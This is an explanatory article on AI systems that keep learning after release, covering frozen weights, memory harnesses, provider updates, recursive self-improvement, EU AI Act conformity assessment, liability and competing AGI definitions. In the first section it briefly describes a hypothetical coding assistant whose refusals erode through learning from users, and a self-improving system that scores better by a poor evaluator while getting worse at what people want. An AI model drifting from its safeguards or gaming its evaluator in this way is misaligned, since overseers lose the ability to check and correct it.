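# Continuous self-improvement as a mark of general AI, and the law of systems that change after release

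## What it means for an AI system to keep improving after release

An artificial intelligence (AI) system keeps improving after release if it continues to gain knowledge or skill once people outside the company that built it start using it. Many definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability, require this kind of continued learning. Most AI regulation, however, is written for a finished product that can be tested once and then sold. How far these two ideas conflict depends on which parts of an AI system change after release and who directs the change.

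### Training, weights and the frozen model

Modern AI systems rest on neural networks, which pass data through layers of connected processing units. Each connection has a weight, a number that records its strength. During training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, so that its performance improves. The resulting skills are not programmed by hand but stored in the weights, which determine how the model responds to input.

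Developers train general-purpose models in stages. In pre-training, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the result, for instance by rewarding outputs they want and penalising those they do not. They then combine the model with other software to make a usable system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system with a chat interface, content filters and web access built around several models. This distinction is important for the law because developers can change the software around a model without changing the model itself.

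The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order of AI development as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing a model means no longer adjusting its weights, so they stay the same however much people use it. Telling a chatbot that it did well, for example, doesn't change its weights, as the news site Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out.

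Freezing a model has drawbacks. A coding assistant trained in January has no information about a software library published in March, and it may repeat an error in one team's code after a hundred corrections. But updating a model after release also carries risks. Neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material, and malicious users could easily corrupt a model that adjusted itself after every conversation. Freezing also makes testing simpler, because a government institute that examines a model for dangerous capabilities is examining the same model that the public will later use.

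### Four routes by which behaviour changes

A system's behaviour can change after release even if its model is frozen, and some models may not stay frozen. A system can change by four routes, which differ in who directs the change and who can see it.

An AI system's weights may keep changing as people use it. In a hypothetical example from Oxford, the weights of a coding assistant called CodeBot shift whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion, so that after six months it is no longer the model that evaluators tested. The developer writes the rule for updating the weights and users supply the material, but nobody chooses the individual changes. If most people who argue with CodeBot's refusals are honest security professionals, and it learns from their satisfaction, it will gradually refuse less, even though nobody attacked it or decided that it should. Such a change is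 hard to detect. The developer can log the updates, but researchers have no mature method for determining from the altered weights what a model has learned, and users see only its behaviour. The law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that no AI laboratory had yet released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use in the way a brain does.

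Alternatively, the system may gain memory, notes or tools while its weights stay fixed. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses the word "harness" for everything around a model that turns it into an agent, a system that pursues a goal through repeated steps. The harness includes instructions, stored memories, libraries of skills and the code that connects them. The chatbot Claude recalls a fact about a user by looking it up in a separate database where the system saved it. Transformer compares this to the man in the film *Memento* who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. The user, the provider or the agent may direct the change. Anyone with access to the stored information can inspect it and delete a bad entry, so *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends keeping what needs auditing in explicit storage outside the weights.

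Memory can still be harmful even when people can read it. Chen and colleagues observe that changes to a harness can accumulate indefinitely. An agent with a year of notes and tools it built itself may act quite differently from the agent the developer released, and a test of the weights alone would miss the difference.

A third possibility, and the most familiar, is that the provider pushes an update. A company might replace the model behind its chatbot overnight, so that the same question gets a different answer in the morning. The provider directs the change and can usually test each version before releasing it, but users are in a weaker position. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines cases where even expert users cannot tell why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version on the same input. The provider may have kept no usable record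 of what changed, the record may be hard to find in technical documents, or a doctor treating an emergency may have no time to read it. Announcing every change would not help, since users would miss the important ones among the trivial. An update can cause trouble even if it raises average performance, because users have learned when to trust the old version and the new one has different weaknesses.

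Finally, the AI may help design its successor, in which case the system already on the market need not change. Chen and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, that Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. By the same account, people still chose which research problems mattered, so people and the AI shared direction, and the AI did much of the execution. Few people outside a developer can observe this process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes how little the public and policymakers know about the systems companies use internally, and Chen and colleagues similarly complain that outsiders can observe the most advanced research practice only through what the laboratories choose to publish.

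The routes can overlap. Wilf-Townsend mentions Cursor, a coding-assistant company that updates its Tab model several times a day. Updates that frequent begin to resemble learning from use if the company bases them on what its users do. The practical difference is whether anyone checks a version before users receive it.

### Learning, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement

These three terms describe different properties, and a system may have one without the others, but writers on AI often use them interchangeably.

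Continual learning is the lasting acquisition of knowledge or skill during use, without the loss of earlier abilities. *RADE* (2026), which proposes a framework for deploying language models safely, argues that a system that takes in frequent updates but loses its earlier abilities has changed without, in practical terms, learning anything. Sources disagree somewhat over where the learning has to take place. The Oxford paper reserves the term for changes to the weights, while *RADE* argues that the demands grouped under continual learning run on different timescales and that developers should not try to meet all of them by changing weights. The disagreement matters legally because laws often refer to systems that "continue to learn", and it is unclear whether that wording covers a system that only accumulates notes.

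A system improves itself when it supplies the training signal, the method or the changes. A spam filter that adjusts as people mark their messages is learning but not improving itself, because people supply the signal and engineers chose the method. A model that sets itself mathematics problems, checks its answers and trains on the correct ones is improving itself. Chen and colleagues stress that "better" always means better according to some evaluator, which could be a proof checker, a set of software tests, another model or a human judge. If the evaluator is poor, the system can improve steadily by that evaluator's standard while getting worse at what people wanted.

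*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford doctoral thesis, combines the two ideas in a strict definition. After its initial training, a continually self-improving system must meet three conditions: (1) it keeps acquiring knowledge in its weights without catastrophic forgetting; (2) it generates its own training signal and gains more from it than from existing human-made signals; and (3) it chooses its own learning algorithm. The first condition is continual learning, and the other two concern whether the system improves itself. CodeBot could meet the first condition alone. Conversely, a developer could let a model generate its own training data in the laboratory and then freeze it before sale, after which it would no longer learn.

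In recursive self-improvement each gain raises the capacity to make further gains. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, provide a notation that makes the difference clear. One round of improvement is

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

where X is the thing under improvement (the weights, say, or the harness), Φ is the feedback on how it performed, k counts the rounds, and I is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. In ordinary learning X changes from round to round and I stays the same. The same is true of much self-improvement. The process becomes recursive when the improver is itself one of the things that improve.

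*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) uses a robot learning to grasp to distinguish self-improvement from recursive self-improvement. With a fixed learning procedure, the robot may handle more objects every week. If it also revises the procedure so that each new object takes fewer attempts than the last, the improvement is recursive. Liu and colleagues stress that rising scores therefore do not establish recursive self-improvement, because a system can produce better agents round after round without changing how it produces them. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made similar distinctions in a 2015 classification, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. The lowest level is self-modification, as in computer viruses that rewrite their own code without getting better at anything. Weak recursive self-improvement optimises performance within a fixed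 framework and runs into diminishing returns, while strong recursive self-improvement improves the system's ability to improve.

The word "self" causes some confusion because it suggests a lone program rewriting its own code. The idea of self-improvement goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a sufficiently capable machine could help design more capable ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reads this as a claim about feedback in technological development, which could equally occur through a research organisation made up of people, AI agents and automated tests. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also uses "self" in a purely structural sense. If that is right, recursive improvement could proceed through a series of frozen models, each helping to build the next. A legal rule that applies only to changes in a product already on sale would not cover this process.

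### Checks before sale and liability after harm

The law can control a dangerous product in two basic ways. It can require a check before sale (*ex ante* control), or it can make someone pay after the product has done harm (*ex post* control). Most legal systems use both.

The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on checks before sale. It divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. A company that sells emergency triage software to a hospital is the provider, and the hospital is the deployer. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, whose intended purpose affects safety or fundamental rights. Credit scoring is one example, although *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) notes that, after an amending law, the duties for it apply only from 2 December 2027. Before a high-risk system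 goes on sale, it must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements. The provider then affirms the result with a CE marking, the label also found on toys and electrical goods. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) observes that the assessment has no expiry date. It stands until someone makes a "substantial modification" to the system.

This arrangement needs a fixed moment because a test result describes the version that was tested. The Act allows either the provider or an outside body to assess a system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that both procedures assume the assessment takes place at one point in time and the system's behaviour will stay within the limits observed then. A system designed to learn after sale does not fit that assumption. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in engineering terms. After release, a model accumulates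 a benchmark report, a review by people who tried to make it misbehave, integration tests and perhaps an external sign-off, all of which refer to a specific set of weights. The paper considers the loss of this certification, more than the cost of computing, the main drawback of letting a model learn in use.

It is perhaps too strict to treat test evidence as worthless after any change to an AI system's weights. A vehicle inspection is still informative about a car whose tyres have since worn down. How quickly test results become outdated depends on how much the system's behaviour has changed, which somebody has to measure.

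Liability after harm also depends on fixed moments, even though a court can look at what the system actually did. A common test in product liability concerns the product's condition when it left the maker's control, and a negligence claim depends on what a particular party knew and did at a particular time. Wilf-Townsend gives an example in which those moments are hard to identify. A developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent, through using the tool for some time, unintentionally changes it until it discriminates illegally against clients. The agent caused the change but was probably the person least able to notice it, while the developer had the expertise but no longer controlled the model. Wilf-Townsend does not settle who should pay, and these facts alone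 may not be enough to decide.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) favours more attention to remedies after harm, because checks in advance cannot anticipate everything that an adaptive system will do. But it also finds that adaptive behaviour, opacity and long chains of developers and users challenge the assumptions of traditional liability law. Relying more on liability and less on prediction therefore does not remove the difficulty that adaptive systems create for the law.

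Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, illustrates this problem with a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, the provider retrains the model overnight on new hospital data for about a month. It also adds constraints meant to reduce unfairness between age groups. The hospital's engineers make further changes without the provider's oversight. Accuracy remains stable, and the provider insists the system is the same, but many of the clinicians think it is substantially different and needs a full reassessment.

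Philosophers know this kind of dispute from the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. Ferrario judges whether a system is the same by its purpose and the standards of proper functioning it has to meet, rather than by its parts. By that criterion, the hospital's system is probably no longer the one that passed the assessment, unless the provider had specified the changes in advance. The criterion works well enough for a product with one stated purpose, but it is much harder to apply to a general-purpose system, which has no single function and might acquire new ones as it learns. Researchers who want to measure general intelligence, like regulators, have to decide what they are judging if the system keeps changing. A score belongs to the version that took the test, while the ability that interests these researchers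 includes the ability to become better than that version.

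## Why learning without outside direction is treated as central to general intelligence

Researchers tied machine intelligence to learning well before anyone spoke of AGI, but they have made two different claims about it. The first is that a system should keep learning once it is in use. The second is that it should do so without people choosing what it learns, from what material and by what method. The older texts mostly support the first claim, and few require the second.

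### From the child machine to a definition of AGI

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing considered how to build a machine that could pass for a person in written conversation. He estimated that about sixty programmers might write the program by hand in fifty years if they worked steadily and threw nothing away, but he wanted a faster method. He suggested writing a simpler program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. A teacher would reward and punish the machine and also give it instructions in a symbolic language.

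Turing's child machine therefore learns under a good deal of outside direction, but Turing expected its teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, while still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He also addressed an apparent paradox, that a machine governed by rules can hardly change its rules. He answered that some rules stay fixed permanently and learning changes only other, more temporary ones. The notation of Liu and colleagues similarly separates the "improver" from the thing it improves.

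According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997 for systems that could acquire general knowledge and reason with it in almost any work that would otherwise need a human. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. That book, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), describes systems that have some understanding of themselves and control over themselves, solve a variety of complex problems, and can learn to solve problems they didn't know about when they were created.

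The last requirement is that a system learn after it is created. A system that learned a great deal in training and then stopped would seem to fail it. One could reply that a language model with fixed weights still learns to solve an unfamiliar puzzle when it reads the rules, though only until the conversation ends. Much of the present dispute is about whether such temporary learning counts.

Pei Wang, another early AGI researcher, treats learning as part of what intelligence means. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. "Insufficient" means that the system has limited computing power, must respond in real time, and must accept new information and tasks whatever their content. A sorting program that always gets the right answer by a fixed method is not intelligent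 by this definition, because it already has all the knowledge and resources it needs. The definition also implies that an intelligent system cannot keep and consult everything it has encountered, so it has to decide what to retain.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to state the idea mathematically in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their informal definition is that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula is

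Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, modeled as a rule for choosing the next action from everything it has observed so far. An environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate, with rewards scaled so that the total never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The term 2^(−K(μ)) therefore gives simple environments more weight. An environment that needs a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20 bits. Σ adds up the weighted rewards over all the environments in E, and the result, Υ, is the agent's intelligence.

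The formula has no term for learning, but an agent must learn to score well because nobody tells it which environment it is in. It has to work that out from what happens when it acts, and since V counts reward from the beginning, an agent that learns slowly scores lower. A routine that suits one environment perfectly would do badly in most of the others. The formula does not address direction in the sense that matters to a regulator, since the reward comes from outside the agent but nobody intervenes to adjust the agent.

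Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general procedure computes K. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) note that Legg and Hutter acknowledged the practical obstacles to turning their definition into a test. Goldfeder and colleagues also object that the definition stresses ability over adaptability, and that no system with finite resources could be strong across so vast a range of tasks. The objection about adaptability is weaker, because an agent could hardly do well in environments it knows nothing about without adapting to them.

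François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning tests, put adaptation at the centre. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that skill at a task shows little about intelligence, because developers can buy skill with built-in knowledge or with enough training data. Intelligence is instead the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks. Leaving out the weights that Chollet attaches to different tasks and ways of teaching them, the measure averages this ratio:

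generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knew at the start, experience is what it has encountered since, and generalisation difficulty is how much the test situations differ from both. If two programs with the same built-in knowledge reach the same standard at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million, the first is much more intelligent by this measure. The ratio does not measure retention, so a system that learned quickly in an afternoon and forgot everything overnight could still score well.

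### Recent definitions and the zero for memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaced the general formula with a list of abilities to test. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The list adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived statistically from over a century of test results. Each of the ten broad abilities counts for 10% of the score, and a total of 100% means AGI.

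| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

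Long-term memory storage, described as the capability to learn continually, is the only ability on which both models scored zero. The sample tasks are easy for people and include naming someone the system met yesterday, recalling the main conflict in last weekend's film, repeating a grocery list, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard mentioned earlier in the week.

The zero depends on some choices by the scorers. *Continual Learning*, an essay that broadly welcomes the definition, says that Hendrycks and colleagues give little detail about how they scored each ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, rates this one highly because it is grounded in established tests, but finds that the weights, the rule for combining them and the treatment of memory remain matters of judgment. A chatbot that saves notes about its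 users could presumably repeat a grocery list, so the zero seems to reflect a decision not to give credit for such notes.

The scores are also old. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used the figures from their table. The score of zero is therefore for a model from the summer of 2025.

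Whether continual learning counts as a tenth of general intelligence or a precondition for it depends partly on how the scores are averaged. Under equal weighting, a system that is perfect in nine abilities but cannot store anything would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would still suffer from a disabling form of "amnesia", so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. *Continual Learning* mentions a proposal by Fourati (2025) to replace the ordinary average with a measure built on generalised means, a family of averages in which a weak score can pull the total down much further. The geometric mean, which belongs to this family, would give the same system 0%.

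Burnell and colleagues also divide intelligence into ten faculties, but they treat learning and memory as separate. They class an inability to update knowledge as a failure of learning, and the later loss of an update as a failure of memory. They list several kinds of learning an AGI should show, including learning from consequences, from watching others and from practice. In the footnote that bears most directly on frozen models, they note that many current systems learn only during training or within a conversation, whereas truly robust and adaptive behaviour requires learning and retaining new knowledge and skills over time. They do not prescribe how a system should do this. Their framework measures what the complete system can do, including its built-in tools, against a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

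Yang's three conditions for continually self-improving AI are stricter about how a system learns. New knowledge has to enter the weights, so a frozen model with a growing file of notes would fail. Yang restricts the definition to neural networks that go through an expensive initial training phase, because the conditions would have no exact meaning without weights and a clear end to that phase. In short, such a system improves itself better than its human creators can. Yang is defining self-improvement, not AGI, and compares the system with its engineers, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system with an educated adult.

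Yang tested the conditions in separate experiments, which show how hard it is to remove outside help. In one, Yang had GPT-4 expand a small set of documents into a large and varied body of text so that a far weaker model could absorb them. A later experiment used no stronger teacher. A model learned to generate new documents from its own training material, and training on these produced up to about 60% of the improvement that a far larger stock of original text would have brought.

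Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) make the fullest case for self-direction in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. They write that today's models learn essentially nothing once deployed. Engineers collect the data, choose the objective, decide the order of training and rebuild the model when its surroundings change. A toddler with a new toy, by contrast, may try it at random, copy another child, follow a parent's instructions or imagine what else it could do, and nobody has to schedule these activities. Dupoux and colleagues propose an architecture with one component that learns by observation, another that learns by acting, and a controller that would take over the engineers' work by switching between the two and selecting what to learn from.

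### The argument from unforeseen tasks

Most of these authors rely on some version of the same argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. A general system has to cope with an open-ended range of tasks, including some that nobody has yet thought of.
2. Its designers can build in only what they know, or have data about, before release.
3. Some tasks will depend on facts or skills outside that stock.
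4. The system must therefore acquire those facts or skills in use, and keep them for as long as it needs them.
5. If people have to notice each gap and retrain the system to fill it, the ability to cope with new tasks belongs partly to those people.

The third step has good support. Dupoux and colleagues point out that real life always produces unseen cases and keeps changing, so a larger training set cannot cover everything. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed make a similar argument in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Under what they call the big world hypothesis, the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations always need updating. Sutton finds the phrase "continual learning" odd because, until recently, nobody would have thought of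 learning as anything but continual.

A system may handle a new task by generalising from what it already has, so handling new tasks may not require learning in use. In Musser's article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that a language model has to acquire a great deal of knowledge about the world to predict the next word well, and that even early models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He concludes that AGI arrived with language. But generalisation can't reveal facts that arose after training, such as what a company decided at yesterday's meeting. The system has to take in that information, and it is an open question whether reading it when a task calls for it is enough.

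A system needs to retain what it learns when a job lasts longer than one session. A new employee who was excellent on the first day but had to start again from nothing each day after that would be of limited use by the end of the year. This seems to be the strongest reason to require continual learning, but it applies to long jobs rather than to intelligence in the abstract.

The last step, from learning to self-direction, is the most doubtful. People also depend on teachers, textbooks and employers to decide much of what they learn, and a doctor is still considered generally intelligent even though a medical school set the syllabus. But the doctor can also notice a gap in their knowledge and work to fill it without a teacher. Kriuk's independent monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes covering many tasks from adapting to new ones without human redesign. Kriuk argues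 that large models cover many tasks very well, but that somebody still chooses the prompt, the documents to retrieve and the settings for further training when the models are adapted to new ones. This is a fair description of ordinary practice, although agents now make some of those choices themselves.

### Necessary condition, symptom or route

Saying that improvement is central to general intelligence can mean at least three things, and the evidence for them differs.

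On one reading, a system must keep improving to count as an AGI, whatever else it can do. Hendrycks and colleagues are committed to this view, since a score of 100% requires full marks for memory storage. *Real AGI*, a forum post that proposes its own definition, reaches the same conclusion by arguing that humans can think about anything with some success, and that thinking about a topic absent from one's training requires learning about it. A person with severe amnesia is the difficult case for this view, because they may reason, converse and solve unfamiliar problems well while forming almost no new memories of events. Most people would say that such a person has general intelligence and a serious disability. If so, durable learning is necessary for an ordinary life but perhaps not for general intelligence. The comparison is imperfect, because an amnesic adult already has decades of experience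 and, as *Real AGI* notes, can still absorb knowledge through repetition.

Another reading treats improvement as a sign that a system has the underlying capacity, though not a very reliable one. A spam filter improves with use but has no general ability. A frozen model may quickly grasp a new task within a conversation yet perform no better next month than it does today. Rising scores from one release to the next are even harder to interpret, since the company's engineers may be responsible for the improvement. Chollet's measure avoids some of these errors because it relates how much a system gained to how much experience it needed, which is more informative than the fact that it improved.

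Improvement may also be a route to generality. Turing proposed building a modest machine and then educating it. I. J. Good's idea of machines that design better machines is a more dramatic version. But systems can also gain breadth by other means. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the total in the table rose by 30 points while the score for memory storage stayed at zero.

Continual learning could still be the last major obstacle to AGI. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) reviewed the abilities on which GPT-5 lost points and judged that ordinary research and engineering would probably fix all of them except continual learning. That needed a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024, though not a new paradigm. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, estimated a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance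 by the end of 2030. *Continual Learning* argues instead that GPT-5's score of zero on continual learning makes confident dates for AGI an illusion, because forecasters have no trend to extrapolate when an ability has shown no progress.

### Definitions that ask only what a system can do

The best-known company definition of AGI, in OpenAI's charter, does not mention learning. It describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that no longer learns could meet this definition if it did the work. So could a series of such systems, each replaced before its knowledge became outdated.

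Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a related approach in *Levels of AGI* (2024), which rates systems by breadth and by performance relative to people. It deliberately considers capabilities rather than the processes behind them. A "competent" AGI, for instance, performs at least as well as the median skilled adult over a wide range of non-physical tasks. Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that even Morris and colleagues' 2025 update places current systems one level lower, at "emerging" AGI. The tasks include metacognitive ones, which involve thinking about one's own thinking, and Morris and colleagues give learning new skills as an example. A definition based on performance can therefore require learning by including it among the tasks.

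There are good reasons to prefer such definitions. An employer or a regulator usually cares what a system can do, and a system can affect jobs or security however it learned. Such definitions also allow people to judge from evidence whether a system qualifies, at least if they state which definition they are using. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought AGI was here, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

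The Remote Labor Index, introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), provides some of the best evidence for the performance view. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent then managed 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. This sixteenfold rise in about a year came through successive releases, without any single system having to learn on the job, which counts against the view that economically useful breadth must wait for continual learning.

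The figure does not show whether agents can do without learning in use. More than half of the projects still fell short, and a self-contained project requires little memory. Having the same agent serve one client for a year would be a better test. The developers also studied the failures and trained again between releases, which is a form of learning. If the company and its models together count as the system that adapts, then the performance view still requires learning, but the learning happens during development instead of in use.

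Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or be able to learn them, and by the range of tasks. They then reject generality itself as a goal. They argue that humans are not general, only good at what evolution required. In their example, Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess because other people are so bad at it, and a modern computer beats him easily. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, that no single learning method works best on every problem, and conclude that with limited resources a specialist will usually beat a generalist.

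Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general with universal intelligence. They argue that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these. The theorem may prove less than Goldfeder and colleagues want, because it treats all possible problems as equally important, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula gives more weight to simple environments and Hendrycks and colleagues consider only what educated adults can do.

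In place of AGI they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also adapt to useful tasks beyond human reach. They measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. This opposes generality but, if anything, makes learning more important. They also think definitions based on learning are easier to test, since one can time adaptation, while a definition based on performance needs an ever longer list of benchmarks. Their main example of successful specialisation, AlphaFold, does not fit the proposal very well. AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins, and it owes its skill to people who designed and trained it for that task. Its success shows the value of specialists, but is little evidence of whether a specialist should direct its own learning.

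### Whether notes and long context can replace changes to the weights

If general intelligence requires lasting learning, a frozen model might still achieve this learning by using stored text. The system can keep notes, and it can also hold its history in a long context window, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once.

Theory gives some support to the idea that a system can learn without changing its own procedure. AIXI, a mathematical agent devised by Hutter, would achieve the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's formula, yet it never rewrites its procedure. It consults a complete record of its experience, considers every computable explanation that fits, and chooses the action with the best expected reward. A fixed rule with a perfect record can therefore learn as well as anything could. But AIXI needs unlimited computing power, and real systems work under the shortage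 that Wang took as his starting point. They have to compress their experience, and can store the result in their weights or elsewhere.

Practical evidence also comes from ARC-AGI-3, which places an agent in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions and leaves it to discover the goal. According to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. It also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Preserving the reasoning raised the score by about 37 points without changing the model's weights. ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that even a perfect result would not prove AGI. The test also does not require an agent to retain anything for weeks.

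Memory systems do well on simple recall. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that they score between 68% and 85% on LongMemEval, which inserts facts into a history of conversations and tests recall of them in a later session. Agents can also save lessons from feedback. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), the researchers instructed three frontier models to check a folder of notes before answering, write down what they had learned under headings general enough to reuse, and revise existing notes instead of adding duplicates.

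Hendrycks and colleagues call long contexts and retrieval "capability contortions", in which a strength in one ability covers for a weakness in another. They argue that long contexts require a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and do not scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Retrieval can find facts, but it does not give the model an integrated memory of its own experiences. They suggest a module that continually adjusts the model's weights to incorporate experience. Yang also objects that retrieval keeps knowledge outside the model, where the context window limits how much it can use.

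The objection about cost may weaken as hardware and methods improve. Khoja and Hiscott quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who suggested training models specifically to learn within the context, perhaps with updates to the weights along the way. A deeper objection is that storing an experience is different from learning from it. *Continual Learning* allows that a model could make progress on long-term storage by mastering an external memory, but continual learning would also require it to refine its internal representations and generalise from what it had stored. LongMemEval cannot measure this difference because, as *Beyond Recall* points out, all its answers are facts stated in the conversation rather than patterns the system had to infer.

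The distinction matters most for skills. A note can fully record a client's preferred date format, a procedure or working code. It is much less clear that notes could convey a radiologist's ability to spot a faint shadow, which the radiologist learned from thousands of examples and could not fully describe. Burnell and colleagues note that in people, learning a skill through practice can happen separately from learning facts. If the same holds for AI systems, written memory would be enough for much office work but not for work that relies on expertise that is hard to write down.

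Longer tests could show how far this is true. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which rates systems by their autonomy, proposes giving a system new facts over several days, testing it the next day and again a week later, and plotting how quickly it forgets. A test of skill would need to be more demanding, perhaps giving a system and a person a month of practice at the same unfamiliar job. Burnell and colleagues add that the person should have the same tools as the machine, which would keep the comparison fair. A frozen model that did as well as the person throughout the month would satisfy most definitions that require learning, but not Yang's.

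## How AI systems change after release, and how their behaviour has shifted

Written notes may not convey every skill, so researchers have looked for ways to change a model's weights without rebuilding it, and to let an agent rewrite the software around the weights. Most of these methods work to some degree, though people still set the limits on each one. Companies also change systems after release, and some of those changes have altered behaviour in ways nobody intended.

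### Why ordinary retraining makes a network forget

Suppose a developer takes a finished model and trains it only on new material. Each step of training changes the weights roughly as follows:

θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ is the weights, L is the model's error on the new material, ∇L is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η is the size of the step. Catastrophic forgetting happens because old and new abilities share the same weights and the formula does not include the model's error on older material. A step that improves a model's Manchu may therefore damage its French, and nothing in the procedure repairs the damage.

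The usual way to keep a model from losing old abilities during further training is replay, which mixes some of the old training data into the new. Replay needs the old data or a good substitute, and it uses computing power to retrain the model on material it has already learned. Another method, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. This protects old abilities but leaves less capacity for new ones.

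A model can also fail to learn the new material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model directly on short passages, then asked it questions about them with the text removed. Its accuracy rose only from 32.7% to 33.5%. When Yang trained a model on a small collection of articles and books, the model answered questions about them less well than before. Yang suggests two reasons. The collection was much narrower than the text the model was first trained on, so heavy training on it may have harmed the model's general command of English. The collection also stated most facts in only one way, and language models generalise poorly from a single statement. For example, a model that has learned "A is B" often cannot work out that B is A.

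### Turning a small library into a large one

Yang's answer, called synthetic continued pretraining, was to have GPT-4 expand documents, as described earlier. The collection held 265 articles and short books, totalling 1.3 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Earlier projects of this kind had used at least 10,000 times as much text.

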